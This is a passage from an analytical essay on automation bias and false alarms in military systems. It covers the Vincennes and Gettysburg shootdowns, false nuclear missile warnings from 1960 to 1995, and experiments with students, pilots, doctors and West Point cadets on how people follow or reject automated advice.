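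The most plausible account combines these explanations. A misheard distance or a reused track number probably led to the report that the aircraft was diving. People who expected an F-14 readily believed the report, and neither the display nor the division of work on the ship made anyone check it.

### Trust in colleagues

Psychologists call the rejection of sound automated advice "algorithm aversion". The *Vincennes* is a poor example of it, because Aegis never indicated that the aircraft was an airliner. Accepting the F-14 label was closer to automation bias, since the crew gave too much weight to one momentary reading from a secondary box, although the main system kept showing only Mode 3. The officers who accepted the report of a dive trusted other people and didn't consult the machine, so neither term describes that error.

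The crew's recent experience may have made the F-14 label more believable. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. An operator who remembered those challenges would have expected a military aircraft. But ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in a single week that July, and the timetable for 3 July listed ten civilian departures from Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor looked at the timetable when the track appeared. It included Flight 655, which was running 27 minutes late.

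### The *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

The *Gettysburg*'s crew also faced real danger in 2024. The cruiser ran air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s group of warships, which was fighting the Houthis in the Red Sea. Investigators found that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December 2024 and took no part in planning the group's first air strikes on Yemen, which the carrier launched three days later.

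Marine Corps Times reports that the air wing's briefing on air defence went out without full approval from the air and missile defence commander and did not reach every unit. The Houthis then struck back earlier than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones, an official said in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors to voice concern.

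While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A surveillance aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it had trouble with its own radar. A jet that first appears on radar late and flying towards the carrier looks more like a missile.

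The watch tagged two F/A-18s as "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles. At 23:25 GMT on 21 December, early the next morning local time, the *Gettysburg* fired at the first, a tanker that had been refuelling other jets. Its two crew members saw the missile turn towards them, ejected just before it hit, and survived. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile coming and lit their afterburners. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire.

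Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." At 23:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff had also noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown a missile. Yet the group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The delay could not have affected the first shot, and an order would have had to reach the ship within about a minute to prevent the second. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators still thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. For the rest of the five minutes, the third jet's safety depended on the cruiser's crew holding fire without an order. Even an order might not have been enough, since The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

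### Faults that the watch did not know about

Friendly jets identified themselves to the *Gettysburg* in two main ways, and both were unreliable. IFF had been failing intermittently during the deployment. Sometimes the replies on the screen were out of date, and sometimes the system did not match them to the shared radar picture. Jets also broadcast their position and identity over Link 16, a military data link, but the link was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 that evening. The outage ended more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot explain them by itself, but investigators also listed a separate fault in how the ship handled these position reports.

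Not knowing that IFF is broken can change what a missing reply seems to mean. Suppose that working equipment gets a valid reply from 95% of friendly jets. A missile never replies, so silence is 20 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. If three of every four approaching objects are friendly, then:

*probability that a silent object is a missile = 20 / (20 + 3) ≈ 87%*

If the equipment is broken and shows no replies from any aircraft, the lack of a reply is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 25%. These numbers are invented, and the real faults were intermittent, but a crew in this position could reason correctly from what it knew and still be far too confident.

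A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem existed "across the board" on the Navy's surface warships, and the Navy has since paid for repairs and retraining. Better training on the *Gettysburg* would not have fixed the software, but the new crew could have learned not to rely on it from a proper handover between watches.

### The Navy's finding on the captain's decision

Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, that faulty equipment did not excuse it, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. Task & Purpose and The Washington Times quote the finding as "neither reasonable nor prudent", while The War Zone quotes it as "neither responsible nor prudent". The investigators also found that Hodges had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. This is much harsher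 than the finding on Rogers, whom Fogarty judged to have acted prudently on the information he used.

Part of the difference is that people elsewhere in the strike group had the information and the time to stop the shots. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. It omits the IFF and Link 16 faults, which makes the incident look more like a failure of the crew alone than the full investigation does.

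The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment problems and lack of proficiency. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) shows that Hodges handed over the ship on 30 January 2025, after nearly two years in command. The Washington Times calls that a standard tour, and the Navy has refused to say whom it disciplined.

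### The case for automation bias on the *Gettysburg*

The *Gettysburg* is a much clearer case of automation bias than the *Vincennes*. Investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The crew made a commission error by firing on the assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working, which the investigators called "expectation and false belief", as quoted in Marine Corps Times.

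Several of the ship's watchstanders told investigators that IFF had failed often, so the crew as a whole had reason to be suspicious of it. But the new watch did not know about the fault that night, and trusting equipment is not necessarily a bias if nobody has said that it is broken. According to the Washington Times, the operators should have recognised the jets as friendly from "multiple data points". These may have included the time of night, the planned return of the strike jets and their route to the carrier, but the public accounts don't list them, so it is hard to judge how obvious the mistake was.

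Telling crews to trust Aegis more would have helped only on Rogers's ship, where his adviser needed to look at the computer's altitude reading. Hodges's team needed to trust it less and ask why it showed no friendly aircraft where they should have expected some.

The published accounts don't establish who or what first identified the jets as cruise missiles. If Aegis software did, the crew accepted a specific wrong classification, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. If the software showed only an unknown track, the crew made the misidentification themselves, much as the *Vincennes*'s crew did when they took Iran Air 655 for an F-14. Better classification software might have prevented the first mistake, but to prevent the second, the ship needed working IFF or a call to the carrier to ask which jets were still in the air.

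## False warnings of nuclear missile attack

A Patriot crew or an Aegis captain can respond to a false alarm by launching an interceptor. A nuclear early-warning system only reports missiles to commanders and political leaders, who could respond to a false report by launching nuclear missiles. That has never happened, but American and Russian systems have both reported attacks that were not taking place.

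### From warning to response

In 1980 the American warning system relied mainly on satellites, which detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars, which detected the missiles some minutes later. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command posts. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

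Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, explain that bombers needed warning because they could survive an attack only by taking off in time. Commanders could launch bombers on an ambiguous warning and recall them, but they could not recall a missile. Under the threshold rule used for labelling tracks, weak evidence is enough to start a bomber's engines, because a mistake wastes little more than fuel, but launching missiles requires far stronger evidence.

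How strong the evidence of an attack must be before leaders launch depends on what they would lose by waiting. An attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos, and in the late 1970s the United States added an option to launch them while an attack was under way. William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, objected in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this, according to the National Security Archive (2019). He added that the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, points out that the United States also has missiles on submarines, which would survive to retaliate. He estimates that a president who wanted to launch on warning would have perhaps ten minutes to decide.

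### How often the alarms went off

Two senators investigated the American missile warning system after a run of false alerts. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of emergency conference. A missile display conference linked the duty officers at the command posts, a threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have included the president.

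| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Not all of the 3,703 routine conferences were false warnings of attack. Some took place because staff had moved or adjusted a sensor, and others because a sensor had picked up another source of heat. The 147 possible threats, none of which was an attack, are a better measure of how often officers had to make a real judgement, which was about once every four days. As with Patriot in Iraq, real attacks were so rare that even a very good system would produce mostly false alarms.

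NORAD staff also thought that faulty computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but they had kept no records before June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five serious false alarms: the four that led to threat assessment conferences and a repeat on 6 June 1980. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says officers resolved the repeat without convening one.

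Frequent alarms can also make operators stop paying attention. Wainstein and colleagues report that in a 1958 test of the bomber-warning radar line across northern Canada, one type of radar set off about 9,750 alarms, of which only 14% were genuine. Another type produced up to four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

The table below summarises the five best-known false warnings of missile attack. The American entries come mainly from official records, and the other two rely much more on later recollection.

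| Date | Cause | Indication | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | The rising moon | Highest alarm level | No predicted impact points | Unknown |
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack on live displays | A mass raid, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Under six minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | A failed chip | Missile counts that kept changing | Sensors showed nothing, and the command posts' counts differed | Minutes to judge, half an hour to stand down |
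| 26 September 1983 | Probably sunlight on high clouds | Five missiles from the United States | Too few missiles for a real attack, and later no radar sighting | Minutes |
| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | One missile climbing near Norway | Its path led away from Russia | Probably under ten minutes |

### Moonrise over Greenland

A few days after the radar at Thule, Greenland, entered service, the moon rose in front of it and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force history. The radar scanned two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, so that a computer could estimate a missile's path from where it crossed each beam. The computer predicted no impact points during the alarm, so the staff treated it as false.

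An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, whereas one from the edge of the radar's range, 2,500 nautical miles away, takes about 0.03 seconds. The radar had sent out more pulses by the time the moon's echo arrived, so the computer could have matched the echo to a later pulse and placed the moon within missile range. The moon took 20 minutes to move from the lower beam to the upper one, far longer than a missile would. This proved that it was not a missile, but waiting for that proof would have used up the entire 15 minutes of warning that the radar was meant to guarantee.

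Later accounts are more dramatic. Wright gives the popular version, in which the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, but notes that some accounts describe calm and others a "sense of panic". Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says the radar reported dozens of missiles. Ray's history, which cites a command history from 1960, includes none of this. An official historian might have left out signs of panic, but would have had less reason to omit the number of missiles.

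Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer. Other harmless objects then caused false alarms, including vehicles driving near the antennas and, later, satellites and their debris.

### A simulated attack and a failed chip

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter, passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), officers at SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD noticed inconsistencies within about a minute. The satellites were working but showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display. The officers formally judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

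The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that staff were testing software on NORAD's computers with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Early press reports had wrongly blamed someone for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Before the false alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. Afterwards, the Air Force built a separate test centre for $16 million.

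Accounts also differ on the military response. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable on this point because he wrote within two weeks of the event and admitted other mistakes, including the launch of fighters and of the president's emergency command aircraft, though he had reason to sound reassuring.

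The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a former CIA director. He wrote in 1996 that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him about a phone call at three in the morning in which Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980.

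The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 in the morning and the fault behind it put the digit 2 in place of zeros, which could easily produce 2,200. The fault could not produce 250, so at least one detail of the story is probably wrong. Odom certainly received one such call, at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, after a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and that he had wondered what to do in the few minutes before the expected impact.

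In June 1980, a chip failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The screen then cleared, but soon afterwards it showed land-based missiles.

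Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD chronology, shows that the last conference still took about half an hour to end. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off during that conference, although the officers on the call already knew there was no attack.

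NORAD's own staff could not see the false numbers because they had no display of what their equipment was sending. The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, lists this as one of three causes, along with the chip and weak error checking. Fixing any one of them beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alerts. Engineers never found out why the chip failed, and the system contained 552 circuit boards of similar design. NORAD then added displays and alarms for its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test the lines.

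Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alerts had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data at every step. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". If "reactions" means starting bomber engines, GAO understated the case, because SAC did that twice. The declassified records contain no sign that anyone prepared to launch missiles. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the same faults could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Soviet leaders might also have reacted to the American precautions. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

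### Two independent kinds of sensor

Hart and Goldwater call the combination of satellites and radars a critical feature of the system. The satellites detect heat and the radars detect solid objects, so something that causes a false alarm in one will not usually cause one in the other. Two sensors of the same kind give much less protection. In 1961, for example, orbiting satellites and debris set off false alarms at both Thule and its sister radar in Alaska.

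Suppose that the satellites falsely report an attack on one day in 1,000, that the radars do the same, and that two false reports on the same day seem to confirm each other. If the faults are independent, the chance of a false confirmation on any given day is:

*0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001*

That is about once in 2,700 years. Now add a shared fault that makes both report an attack on one day in 10,000:

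*0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101*

The system would now falsely confirm an attack about once in 27 years. The shared fault is ten times rarer than a fault in either kind of sensor, but it makes false confirmation about 100 times as common. Making the satellites and radars ten times more reliable would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared fault.

The faults of 1979 and 1980 were in NORAD's computers and message lines, which handled reports from every kind of sensor. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could still check the warnings because the satellites and some radars also sent data directly to the command posts. If all the data had come through NORAD, both false attacks could have appeared fully confirmed.

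Communications can also depend on a shared part without anyone realising it. In 1961 SAC lost contact with both NORAD and Thule, which could have meant that an attack had destroyed them. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the lines were supposed to follow independent routes, but they all passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC alerted its bases. A bomber near Thule then radioed the radar station there and reported that there had been no attack.

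Requiring two kinds of sensor also makes missed or late warnings more likely. If each kind detects 95% of attacks and their failures are independent, both will detect the same attack only about 90% of the time. The radars detect missiles minutes after the satellites do, so waiting for them uses up part of the half-hour. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This made another false alert less likely but could delay the bombers' escape from a real attack.

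Two kinds of sensor can confirm that a missile exists, but not that it is attacking. On 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's projected path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would have confirmed only that the missile was real. Officers needed a better estimate of where it was going, and got one as the flight continued.

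### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. The operators thought it looked like a submarine-launched missile, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

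The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket's path soon showed that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. Public evidence of how seriously Russia took the warning comes mainly from Yeltsin's remark and later accounts, and some specialists doubt that anyone considered retaliating. Better sensors would have tracked the rocket more accurately but could not have shown who had launched it or why, information that the notice from Norway would have provided.

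### Petrov's decision

People cite the false alarm of September 1983 more often than any other as proof that a human should be able to overrule the machine. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite-warning centre when the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Most of the detail comes from interviews he gave years later. Petrov's job was to assess and report the warning; he had no authority to launch, and his superiors could still have waited for radar evidence. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) may therefore overstate his role when it says that only his doubt stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles.

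Petrov's best reason to doubt the warning was that it showed only five missiles. The United States had more than a thousand land-based missiles and was very unlikely to start a nuclear war with so few. Suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all satellite faults would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then multiply the odds of a fault, relative to a real attack, by 50. The satellite system was also new, and Petrov recalled distrusting it.

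The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence at that point, because even in a real attack Soviet radars would have shown nothing until the missiles rose above their horizon, many minutes after launch. Relations with the United States were very bad, which made an attack more likely than in calmer years. A small first strike was conceivable, since Soviet leaders feared an attack aimed at them personally. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at about even. His doubt was reasonable, but he could not have been sure he was right.

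Petrov's success does not show that officers who doubt warnings are good at telling false ones from real ones. An officer who had dismissed all 147 possible threats in the American figures without examining any of them would have been right every time. Because the records contain no real attack, they can show how often people correctly reject false warnings, but not how often the same people would reject a real one. The records are also biased towards false warnings that did not lead to war, since a nuclear war might have left nobody to compile them.

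In 1980, Hart and Goldwater praised the officers who had recognised the false data but questioned whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began during it. An enemy could exploit that weakness by causing false alarms for weeks before attacking. The experience of Patriot crews in 2003 showed how this might work, when weeks of false tracks made some soldiers doubt a real missile.

### Artificial intelligence in early warning

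Machine learning could take over the routine work of sorting thousands of harmless heat signals. It would not get tired, and officers would have more time for the few signals that matter. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions about nuclear weapons, not to replace them. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

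Promises to keep a person in charge of the launch decision address only part of the problem. In 1979 and 1980 people were in charge throughout, and the danger came from false warnings on their screens. Even a program with no control over any weapon could badly mislead a leader with ten minutes to decide if it wrongly reported an attack with 99% confidence.

That confidence would be hard to check because developers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack and would have to train the software on test launches and simulations. A network trained on simulated attacks might well have given the false attack of November 1979 a very high score, because it was also a simulation. Confidence scores can also fail quickly when conditions change, as they did within three days in the experiment with a coastal radar in China. The radar echoes from the moon in 1960 were a much bigger departure from what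 the designers had expected.

The way engineers connect the software to the sensors may matter more than the software's accuracy. If a single program combines satellite and radar data, a mistake in that program can affect the warnings from both. Using separate programs for the satellites and the radars would preserve more of their independence, provided the same developers had not trained both on the same simulations. Command posts would also still need direct access to the sensor data, which officers used to recognise that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false.

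## Experiments on automation bias

Experimenters can measure how an automated aid changes people's decisions by giving it to some participants and not others, and by making it fail at chosen moments. Investigators of the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns had no such comparison, so they could not know what the same crews would have done without the computer. Much of the experimental work used simulated cockpits or medical tasks, so its error rates don't carry over directly to a missile battery.

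### The 1999 experiment

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. The eight flights contained 100 of these events.

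Half the students had a monitoring program that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the program could be wrong, but said that the map and gauges were always right. The program gave the right prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and the wrong prompt for another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not give the unaided group's score on the last six events, but it can be calculated by subtraction from the total.

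| What the program did | Events | Correct with the program | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the same results as error rates. Students with the program missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the program also followed about 65% of its six wrong prompts (commission errors). Only one of them followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

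Yet the program improved the total score by five events. A right prompt raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, a missing prompt lowered it by 38, and a wrong prompt lowered it by 65. If missing and wrong prompts are equally common, their average cost is about 51 points, and the program breaks even when the share of faulty outputs, *f*, satisfies:

*13 × (1 − f) = 51 × f, so f ≈ 20%*

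This assumes that people would rely just as heavily on a worse program, which they probably wouldn't. It also treats every mistake as equally bad. Missing a gauge in the simulator harmed nobody, but a single wrongful shot in air defence can outweigh many correct responses. An aid can therefore improve a crew's average score while making the worst outcome more likely.

The students underestimated the program's reliability, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. On average they guessed 81 or 82%, when it was about 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions. A stronger clue to why they followed it is that students who felt the program had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more omission and commission errors (the correlation for commission errors was 0.66).

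Students who thought the program gave more wrong prompts made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka concludes the opposite, that the students who trusted the program's reliability most made the fewest errors. That would be correct only if the table scored reliability, but the table's labels refer to faults. Even if the labels are right, distrust may not have prevented the errors, because students who kept checking the gauges would have made fewer errors and also noticed more of the program's faults.

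Aviation Today suggests that people may take mental shortcuts, put less effort into a shared task, feel less responsible for it, or treat the computer as an authority. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It is evidence against the idea that the program let students put their effort elsewhere, because students who had it were no better at following the target with the joystick than those without it, and found the session just as difficult.

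### A second person and a warning

Patriot has two people at its main consoles, so it matters whether a second person catches the errors. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 working in pairs. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone.

However, the pairs were not organised to check each other. One student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped monitor the display and worked through up to 75 multiplication problems. Patriot gives one operator the job of protecting friendly aircraft, which may work better. With 96 crews divided among many combinations of conditions, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from working in pairs.

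Skitka also varied the instructions. Crews whose standard training said they could check the prompts followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong ones. Crews who were told they must check every prompt followed 3.3, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. Crews who were taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference.

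None of these measures reduced omission errors, probably because people can check a wrong prompt but get no signal when an event is missed, so they have to watch the gauges constantly. A similar lesson might help a missile crew question a false threat label, but it would help less if the software had dropped a real missile from the display.

### Pilots and doctors

Professionals make the same errors as students, who may follow a computer because they have little expertise. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist told pilots with an engine on fire to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

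According to Aviation Today, pilots in another simulation, of flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, were reminded during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine after a false fire message. Yet the same pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

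In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability would make airline-type crews more careful. Imposing accountability had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord did better. A sense of responsibility may prevent errors, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. In the same study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

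Experience may fail to help because a reliable system rarely gives its users a reason to doubt it. Suppose a system makes one error in every 1,000 outputs. An operator who diligently checks 500 of them has a 61% chance of finding no errors at all:

*0.999^500 ≈ 0.61*

In months of work, that operator has seen only evidence that checking is a waste of time. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera supports this explanation. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

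In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and experience do not remove automation bias, which they treated as a product of excessive trust. Skitka's experiment suggests that training can still reduce it, since one kind cut commission errors by about a third. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the review, the bias is stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis, and also when users are not shown the aid's confidence level in each case. Patriot's semi-automatic mode recommends a specific action, namely an engagement.

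Medical experiments show that automation bias also occurs outside busy cockpits. Lyell and others gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. In simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33% and commission errors by 66%, compared with having no advice. When Dratsch and others gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, accuracy fell at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions, the opposite of the pattern in pilots' omission errors, so experience probably doesn't consistently increase or reduce automation bias.

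Rosbach and others (2025) is the most useful medical study for air defence because it tested experts under time pressure. Twenty-eight pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases they gave up their own estimate for the AI's, which improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it made the errors larger. A hurried missile crew might show a different pattern, because a decision to fire or hold fire cannot be wrong by a small amount.

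### Identifying aircraft

In the experiment closest to air defence, people had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran it in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They published the results in 2024. People changed their answers more readily when the researchers described their adviser as thoroughly tested. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

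For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After practising on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit, they had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more. In the first five rounds, the features were clear enough to check against a guide, but in the last five, one feature could be completely hidden.

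After giving a first answer, participants received advice in most rounds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice and could not revise their answer.

| Measure | Comparable civilians | Cadets |
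|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice, from the paper's tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer after advice, from the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The paper's tables and text give different rates for how often participants changed their answers. The tables count every change in rounds with advice. The rates in the text are about half as high and may leave out some rounds, but the paper neither explains the difference nor gives a separate definition. Cadets changed their answers roughly half as often as civilians on both measures, so this comparison is more dependable than the rates.

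The two rates for following wrong advice are easier to reconcile. The lower rate includes rounds in which the AI's advice was right, which was about half of the time. Leaving out those rounds roughly doubles the rate. The higher figures, which the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, are therefore the better measure of how people respond to a bad recommendation.

### Why the cadets did better

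Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than similar civilians, and suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may be the reason. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals (4% to 12% for cadets and 15% to 21% for civilians) do not overlap.

Skill is a more serious alternative explanation. During practice, civilians chose correctly between the two possible answers 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while cadets were right 77% of the time. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking an adviser's answer, but the cadets had good reason to resist it. After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than civilians'. But five practice aircraft measure skill only crudely, so the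 adjustment can't remove all of its influence.

The same analysis gives little support to the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets from errors. They scored much higher than the civilians on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but within each group, a higher score did not predict fewer errors. The cadets may have done better because West Point's selection is demanding, or because they took a military identification task more seriously than civilians answering a survey.

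The surveys were also three years apart. The researchers argue that this matters little because recognising a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology, and they doubt that most people's understanding of AI had changed much. Yet they attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to wider use of AI tools since 2022. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended an American academy. American students surveyed in 2025 would have made a better comparison group.

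Even if West Point did make the cadets more careful, working crews could behave differently. The cadets worked alone on a survey for about 12 minutes, looking at one aircraft at a time. Their AI adviser was wrong about half the time, while a crew may work for months with a system that always seems to be right. If Lyell and Coiera's finding applies, the cadets' 8% could rise considerably under those conditions. The experiment also measured only commission errors, so it doesn't show whether cadets would notice a threat the software had missed.

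### Rejecting correct advice

People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. Research since 2015 has documented people avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed human judgment. Kahn and colleagues report aversion rates of 44% for cadets and 45% for civilians in the aircraft task, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

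Those figures are probably much too high. The paper says that it examined only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' 516 rounds are about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice:

*236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 44% with AI advice ≈ 520*

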